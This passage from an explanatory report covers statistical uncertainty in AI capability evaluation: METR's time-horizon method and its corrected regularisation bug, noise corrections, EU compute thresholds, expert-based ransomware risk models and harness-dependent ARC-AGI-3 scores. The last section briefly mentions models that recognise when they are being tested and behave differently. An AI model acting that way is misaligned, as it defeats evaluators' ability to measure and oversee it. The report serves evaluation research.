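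The method also helps evaluators find problems in the benchmark. The difficulty labels that the question writers gave GPQA-Diamond had little relation to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. On two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their performance varied in different ways. On the part that asks about small tables of data, performance varied more from question to question, so an evaluator who wanted a more precise score would gain more from adding new questions. On the part that asks whether arguments are logically valid, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so repeated attempts would help more.

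The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed, and NIST claims the advantage only for a mixed model that fits the data well. The demonstration had many models answering many short questions. A developer who has run one new model on fifty long agent tasks has much less data to check those assumptions with, and may do better with the plain average and its wider interval. Evaluators who want to try the approach can find guidance and free software for a closely related Bayesian method in *HiBayES* (Luettgau et al., 2025).

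### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon shows in more detail how much can depend on the statistics, because METR publishes its data and code and has critically examined its own method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks from software engineering and research. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The time horizon is also expressed in this human time, not the time the AI model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

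The AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the probability of success depends on the task's length *t* in this way:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

This S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. The value *h* is the 50% horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. The formula closely resembles the mixed model above, except that METR takes each task's difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from the AI models' results.

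To get the 80% horizon, METR sets the odds to 4 to 1 and solves for the length:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If *β* is 0.6, it is only about 1.2 hours. Two AI models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do shorter work:

| Task length | Success at *β* = 0.6 | Success at *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
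| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% | 91% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

The slope matters even more at higher reliability. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would be about 7 minutes at *β* = 1 and 20 seconds at *β* = 0.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

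METR fits *h* and *β* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups the suite into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks and weights each task by 1/√(family size). In a family of sixteen, each task counts a quarter as much as a task with no related tasks, so the whole family counts four times as much as that single task instead of sixteen times.

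METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many artificial samples drawn from the real one. The program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve each time. Drawing families first matters because an AI model that passes one task in a family will often pass the others, so these tasks provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

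The intervals are wide. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous tasks are among those where a model always succeeds, its 50% horizon understates how reliably it can do them.

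### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its program had not been finding the most probable values of *h* and *β*. METR explains that the program had instead been maximising:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − *β*²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so the program produced a flatter curve with a slightly worse fit. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it on purpose to keep a curve from following random noise too closely. METR had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero. The corrected program multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

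The flatter curve changed the 50% horizon because most of the evidence about a model comes from tasks on one side of that horizon. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly show how it does on tasks shorter than its horizon. Suppose it succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 12 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 80% at three hours, it reaches 50% at 14 hours. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon. If it succeeds at 20% of twelve-minute tasks, its horizon is 3 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 2.6 minutes with a slope of 0.9.

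The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Correcting it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's January 2026 figures, including a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

A 20% error is small beside an interval that runs from 5 to 66 hours, but the interval could not have revealed it. The bootstrap fitted every artificial sample with the same faulty program, so all the resulting estimates were off in the same direction. Such an error would matter more to a developer who compares the central estimate with a fixed limit. For example, the penalty alone could push an estimate over a ten-hour limit, to 12 hours.

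### Testing the calculation on simulated data

Evaluators can catch this kind of fault by running the program on data for which they already know the answer. They invent an AI model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, and use the formula to calculate its chance of success on every task in the suite. Then they feed these probabilities into the program as if they were observed success rates. The data contain no random variation, so a program that maximises the likelihood has to return 12 hours and 1, apart from rounding. A program with the penalty would return a slope below 1 and, for a model this strong, a horizon above 12 hours. Evaluators should repeat the test with a weak invented model, for which the penalty would make the estimated horizon too short.

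The next step is to simulate individual passes and failures. One simulated set of results isn't enough, because its estimate might be off by 30% by chance. If the evaluators simulate 400 sets, the uncertainty in the average estimate falls to about 30% / √400, or 1.5%, which is small enough to reveal a consistent error of 10%. They can also check the confidence intervals, since about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value of 12 hours. For this check to be fair, the evaluators have to simulate families whose tasks tend to succeed or fail together, because the bootstrap is meant to account for that correlation.

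These simulations show whether the program does what its designers intended, so they belong to verification. They can't show that real AI models follow the logistic curve, because the evaluators used that curve to generate the simulated data. To find out how much the assumption matters, the evaluators can simulate an AI model that breaks it, for example one that fails 1% of tasks however easy they are, and see how far the estimate moves.

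METR ran a similar experiment on real results. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the new record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

This happened because AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. If it fails once in 50, the program can fit this only by flattening the whole curve to a slope of about 0.6. The flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so a few failures on easy tasks can make a model look more capable of long ones. Once METR removed the failures on short tasks, the curve could become steeper again.

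### Mistakes and defensible choices

The penalty was a mistake because METR's program did not carry out the calculation METR intended. The logistic curve, despite its odd behaviour, is a choice. Other competent statisticians might choose differently, and METR acknowledges that several alternatives are just as reasonable. Evaluators need to correct any mistakes and recalculate the old results, and to show how much the estimate would change if they had made other defensible choices. They should also choose the main method before they see a new model's results, since otherwise a developer could pick whichever curve puts its model below the limit.

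METR tried about a dozen alternatives. Some gave every AI model a small chance of failing even the easiest task. Others used curves that fall more gradually at the ends, reduced the influence of extreme results, or smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally changed less, because more of METR's tasks were too hard for them, so the data constrained their curves better. Most alternatives reduced the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

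METR compared the methods by testing how well each one predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It left out one family of tasks, fitted a curve to an AI model's results on the others, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every model. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best on both of METR's error measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR's standard method does, seems to add more noise than information. Several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well.

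The comparison favours the shared slope, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a lower horizon of a little over 8 hours. But this evidence is limited because the left-out families come from the same suite. The test measures how well each method predicts tasks of the lengths METR already has, and can't show which curve is right for longer ones.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, which means that a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. When METR used only the private tasks, the 50% horizons of most models moved by 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's post gives some of the values below only through percentages, so they are approximate:

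| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all AI models, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard method, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| One slope for all AI models, private tasks only | about 5 h 45 min | about 1 h 5 min |

METR found little evidence that contamination caused the drop. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public research tasks in which the model has to optimise something. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop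 just shows how much a few tasks can influence the result.

That explanation clears the model of cheating but does not make the estimate more certain. If a developer had set a limit of ten hours, whether Claude Opus 4.6 was above it would have depended on a handful of tasks. Combining two reasonable choices, a shared slope and private tasks only, cuts the estimate by more than half, to just above the lower end of METR's interval.

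### The shortage of long tasks

Critics had already objected that METR had too few long tasks to support its headline figures. When METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* criticized the test for covering only 14 samples. That can't be the whole suite, which had 170 tasks at the time. But by METR's count, only 14 tasks took people eight hours or more.

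A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from so few tasks can be. Suppose a model passes half of 14 long tasks, the tasks are independent, and no other data constrain its horizon. The 95% interval for its success rate is then about 24% to 76%. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, moving from 50% to either end of that interval changes the task length by a factor of about 7. With 31 tasks, the factor is about 3.4.

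METR told readers that the upper limit of over 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 was probably noise, and in January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. It called the new intervals "still very wide" and said it was working on more long tasks. After the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR's David Rein warned again, in a post that Lee quotes, that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

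This is a fair answer to the charge that METR hides the noise, but the larger suite also changed the estimates, even though the AI models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Nearly all the new estimates were within the old intervals, so the intervals were wide enough. But a developer who had set a three-hour limit using the old suite would have found that GPT-5 exceeded it on the new one.

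The critics' second objection concerns the people whose completion times set the task lengths. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes these testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, which answers doubts about their competence but not about their number. The objection is particularly strong for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the other lengths.

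By May 2026, AI models had become too capable for even the larger suite to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR published a further revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new measurements with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish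 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks address the old suite's most serious statistical weakness, because METR can again test strong models on work they might fail. But human times are harder to obtain for these tasks, since each measurement requires someone to work for a week or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis that allows for errors in those times, finds that the doubling time hardly changes but the horizons are less robust. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasters who care mainly about the trend, but less so for a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, who needs the horizon itself.

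## Uncertain inputs and how their errors carry through

A time horizon depends on how long people take to complete each task, and METR has had to estimate many of those times. Other capability estimates use the computing power used to train a model, or experts' opinions about what attackers can do. A program that calculates correctly will still give a wrong result if one of these inputs is wrong. Evaluators therefore have to find out how large the errors in their inputs might be and how much each error changes the result.

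### Random error, systematic error and missing measurements

People take different amounts of time to do the same task for reasons that have little to do with the task, so a single measurement may be too high or too low. In March 2026 METR estimated the size of this random error from tasks that more than one person had completed. About 80% of single attempts took between a third and three times the task's true length, meaning the average that a very large number of attempts would approach.

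METR describes this spread with a standard deviation of 0.78 on a scale of natural logarithms. The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so a single attempt is usually within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. METR rounds this to 3. When it has several attempts at a task, it averages them, and the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts:

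| Successful attempts | Standard deviation (log scale) | 80% of averages are within a factor of | Range for a task of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 3 to 22 hours |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 5 to 13 hours |
| 16 | 0.195 | 1.28 | 6 to 10 hours |

Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. METR times skilled professionals, but acknowledges in a January 2026 commentary on its method that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If those engineers would need half the time, averaging sixteen attempts per task instead of using one would still leave METR's times twice as long as theirs.

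How evaluators process the times can have a similar effect. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the arithmetic mean is 10 hours, but the geometric mean, which METR uses, is the square root of 4 × 16, or 8 hours. METR says the arithmetic mean would make its average times about 25% longer. It also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would increase METR's task lengths. These conventions are defensible, but METR says different ones could change its horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

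Sometimes nobody has measured the input, as with the completion times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite. METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and found about 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. If the errors in the 26 estimates are independent, they largely cancel in the average. But if researchers tend to underestimate long tasks by half, the average will be too low by half as well. METR can't easily test for this because it has so few measured times for long tasks, and the factor of 4 comes mostly from shorter ones.

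Such an error could also affect the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if METR's researchers consistently misjudge the length of long tasks, they could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Why the longest tasks tend to be overestimates

Even random errors in estimating task length lead to consistent overestimates among the tasks labeled longest. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take 4 hours and 20 that take 16. A researcher estimates 60% of each group correctly, 20% at four times their true length, and 20% at a quarter of it. The researcher will label 32 tasks as taking 16 hours, of which 12 really do and 20 take 4. The true average for these 32 tasks is 8.5 hours.

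If a researcher estimates 16 hours for tasks that really take about 8, a model that passes half of them would get a horizon of about 16 hours, roughly twice the real length of the work. Tasks that really take 64 hours could offset this error if the researcher underestimated some of them at 16, but not in a suite that has no tasks that long. METR's suite lists no task at more than 30 hours, and METR therefore thinks its estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high.

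The noise also mixes easier and harder tasks at each labelled length, so success falls more gradually as labelled length increases. This flattens the fitted curve, as METR's accidental penalty on the slope did. The flatter curve again gives a longer 50% horizon for the strongest models and a shorter 80% horizon for models in general.

METR had said in its January commentary that adding random noise to the human times barely affected its results. This is consistent with the later finding because the January statement was mainly about the long-run trend. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so a threefold error in some task lengths hardly changes the trend. The same error matters much more when estimating the horizon of a single model that is close to the longest tasks.

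METR first tested the effect by changing only one input. It is fairly confident that several of its tasks take at least eight hours, so it capped all task times at eight hours and recalculated. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task times can't be the only reason for the long horizons. The test is easy to understand, but it can't correct errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

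### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR's second test was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Evaluators can't remove the noise from their data, but they can add more, watch what happens to the result, and work backwards. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much noise the data already contain. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n* for a task that *n* people had completed, and 1.05 for a task with only a researcher's estimate.
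2. Multiply each task length by a random factor, so that the data contain extra noise with a variance of *λ* times the existing one. METR made 200 such datasets for each value of *λ* and calculated the horizon for each dataset.
3. Fit a curve to the results. METR assumed that the horizon with added noise equals the observed horizon × e^(*bλ*), and estimated *b*.
4. Set *λ* to −1, which takes away as much noise as the data had to begin with. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−*b*).

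For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the formula, adding as much noise as the data already had must have lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. But the effect varied widely between datasets, with 95% of the results between no change and a 150% increase. Correcting for the two ends of that range instead of the average gives horizons of 12 hours and just under 5 hours.

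METR judges that correcting for noisy task times could reduce the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction would perhaps raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, with a range from 0% to 50%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

The correction also brought METR's alternative curves closer together. For the version that gives all AI models the same slope, SIMEX reduced the estimate by only 6%, from a little over 8 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes. After correction, this version, the standard one and two others all gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The small change with a shared slope suggests that noise lengthens the standard estimate mainly by flattening the curve. However, the agreement does not make the correction more certain,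 because all four estimates depend on the same assumptions about the noise.

The last step is the weakest because METR has data only for added noise and extends the curve into a region where it has no data. The direction of the correction is better supported than its size. A developer with a ten-hour limit could not use the corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that limit, because the plausible range extends to 12 hours.

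Timing more people on long tasks would help more than another statistical correction. The 80% range for a task is a factor of about 4, which one successful attempt would reduce to 2.7 and four would reduce to 1.65. Four attempts at a 16-hour task would take about 64 hours of skilled work, so evaluators might start with the tasks closest to the horizon of the model they are about to assess.

### Training compute

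Some estimates and rules start from the resources used to build a model, because these figures are available before anyone tests it. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

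A provider can calculate compute from its hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

For many language models it can also multiply the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of text fragments used in training, and then by six. Developers of closed models often publish none of these figures, so outsiders have to infer them from clues such as the size of a data centre. Suppose an outsider's best guess is 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% of that speed. The result is about 1.0 × 10²⁵, right at the threshold. The outsider can then vary one input at a time:

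| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Compute if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 3,000 to 8,000 | 0.6 to 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Days | 60 | 40 to 90 | 0.7 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of peak speed | 40% | 30% to 50% | 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The table shows that better information about the number of chips would help most. It doesn't show how uncertain the total is, because several inputs can be wrong at once. The total would be 0.3 × 10²⁵ if all three inputs were at their lowest values and 3.1 × 10²⁵ if all three were at their highest, but either is unlikely if the errors are unrelated.

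The outsider can get a realistic range from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the ranges in the table each have a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, about 90% of the totals will be between 0.5 and 2.0 × 10²⁵. If the guesses about chips and days come from the same unreliable news report, their errors may not be independent and the range should be wider.

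A provider knows its own hardware, so regulators can ask it for more precise estimates. In an annex on compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

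A 30% margin of error matters only near the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. To be sure it is below the threshold, it would need an estimate below about 0.77 × 10²⁵.

One of the Commission's examples shows how an assumption can decide whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The Commission estimates the compute of an image model from 200,000 hours of chip time and a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, assuming the chips ran at 50% of that speed. The result is about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, just above the lower threshold of 10²³ that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models. At 35% of peak speed, the total would have been about 0.76 × 10²³, below that threshold.

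Authorities may also struggle to check what providers report. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the challenges of estimating compute for complex model designs and of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

The larger uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute required falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. If a capability took 10²⁵ operations to reach, the central estimate implies it would take about 3 × 10²³ two years later. At the low end of the range it would still take 10²⁵, and at the high end only 4 × 10²¹. An error of 30% in the compute itself is small compared with this 2,500-fold spread.

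The Commission's counting rules add a systematic error. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, it doesn't have to count the compute that went into the larger model. The small model may then be much more capable than its official compute suggests. The act partly allows for such mismatches, because the Commission can extend the duties that apply above the threshold to the provider of a model below it if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model lacks such capabilities.

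### Expert judgement in risk models

A release decision depends on how much harm a capability could cause, and there are even fewer measurements of that. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that risk models for AI will at first have to rely heavily on experts, because some threats have no precedent. It points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants.

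*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries this for nine kinds of cyberattack. It calculates the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It first estimates these factors for a world without useful AI, then estimates how they would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain benchmark tasks.

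Their most detailed example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. To succeed, a group has to complete every step in a chain. Murray and colleagues built the estimates without AI from crime statistics, case studies and, where these ran out, plain assumptions. The last column of this table multiplies their most likely values to get the number of ransoms paid in a year, about 38, and shows how that number changes when one input moves from its low to its high value:

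| Input without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) | Ransoms paid per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | 4 to 153 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 14 to 96 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% | 16 to 58 |
| Running malicious software | 20% | 50% | 90% | 15 to 69 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | 14 to 49 |
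| Spreading to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% | 29 to 47 |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% | 19 to 64 |

Five further steps, such as finding and copying the data, have most likely values between 80% and 90%. The number of groups matters most in this calculation. But the table leaves out the damage per attack, and Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values doesn't give a proper average. They therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation for the full model. Across the nine kinds of attack, they found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so learning the true value of any one would have left most of that uncertainty in place. No single factor consistently explained the increase in risk from AI either.

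The range for the number of groups is also narrower than the evidence justifies. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals or gangs who rent ransomware from larger groups, assuming that three large suppliers have 150 such customers each and five smaller ones have 50 each. They then estimate what share are groups of the right size, what share attack companies of this size, what share both steal and encrypt data, and what share get in through a software flaw. For the low and high values, they change several of these shares but keep the 700, even though nobody has measured it. If the real number were 1,400, every value in that row would double.

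### Multiplying along the chain

Nine of the steps, from getting into the network to disrupting the victim's systems, determine whether an attack works technically. If all nine were at their low values, the chance of success would be 0.1%. If all were at their high values, it would be 43%, nearly 400 times as high. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and a rough calculation gives a 90% range whose upper end is only about 12 times its lower end. The true uncertainty depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

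Errors in the inputs probably move together to some extent, since an expert who overrates attackers at one step is likely to do so at the next. Murray and colleagues allow for this by having the program pick one expert at random and draw all the inputs from that expert's estimates before it moves on to another. If the program took each input from a different expert, a pessimist's errors would offset an optimist's and the final range would be too narrow.

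The probabilities also depend on one another. Suppose an attacker succeeds at each of two steps 80% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences, and 20% of the time against the other half. Averaged over all companies, each step succeeds half the time, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The correct answer is 34%, because an attacker who has passed the first step is probably facing a weak company, where the second is easier. Over nine steps, this kind of mistake could make a risk look several times too small. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of success at each step given that the previous one succeeded.

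### How reliable the experts' estimates are

To find out how AI would change the ransomware estimates, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, their confidence that the true value lay within that range, and their reasons. They then discussed the results in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated again. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that an expert's range describes how unsure the expert is, not how much real attacks vary.

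The ransomware model has ten inputs, each with five levels of AI capability, so a full set would have required fifty estimates from each expert, each with a range and an explanation. Murray and colleagues reduced the number by skipping steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respect their colleagues' knowledge. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were very confident in unusual views. One expert apparently overlooked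 the estimate without AI and gave a figure three times lower, an error that apparently survived both discussion and a second round.

For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different specialists. One human expert reviewed the answers. On the ransomware example, which had estimates from both groups, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, but most of the published results depend on the language model's lower estimates.

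Some of those results also show how the width of a range can change the average. For two kinds of attack, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with 2025 AI models than with no AI. This was partly because the language model predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI.

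For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With values of 0, 10 and 60, the average is about 16.7. With values of 5, 10 and 15, it is 10. The most likely value is the same in both cases, but the average falls by 40% just because the estimator left out the unlikely high values. A reader who saw only the totals could conclude that AI had made these attacks less dangerous.

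### Are such numbers falsely precise?

One objection is that multiplying a dozen guesses produces a number that only looks scientific. Nuclear engineers can check some of their estimates against records of how often pumps and valves fail, but attackers rarely report their failures. Murray and colleagues accept much of this. They call their figures illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the numbers can help compare risks and set priorities.

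A good reason to publish numerical estimates is that experts can see exactly where they disagree. If two people on a release committee both call a risk "moderate", one may be thinking of ten criminal groups and the other of a hundred, and neither will notice. A committee that approves a model without any numbers still relies on beliefs about how many attackers there are and how much the model would help them, and leaving those beliefs unwritten doesn't make them more certain.

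This reply justifies stating the inputs and their ranges, but it doesn't make the total reliable, because the ranges cover only what the experts were asked about. The model assumes that attackers can get past all of an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions probably make the estimated risk too high, but the model may also understate very rare and very costly attacks, which experts find difficult to include in an average. A developer who uses such a model should list these fixed assumptions beside the result and recalculate it with different ones. For instance, if safeguards stopped half of all attackers from using the AI model, the added risk from AI would fall by roughly half, and no expert's range would have included that possibility.

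## Test conditions, and models that react to being tested

Test conditions are also inputs, and changing them can shift a score more than most of the errors described so far. A score of 16% applies to a particular version of a model, with its safeguards on or off, and to a particular reasoning effort, set of tools, budget and number of attempts. Some recent models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

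### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. ARC Prize reports both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and finish in few moves.

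A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next except what the harness sends back to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning. When the record grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

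| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Evaluators who vary one setting at a time can miss this. If they tested reasoning effort only with the Provider Adapter, they would conclude that it makes almost no difference.

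OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

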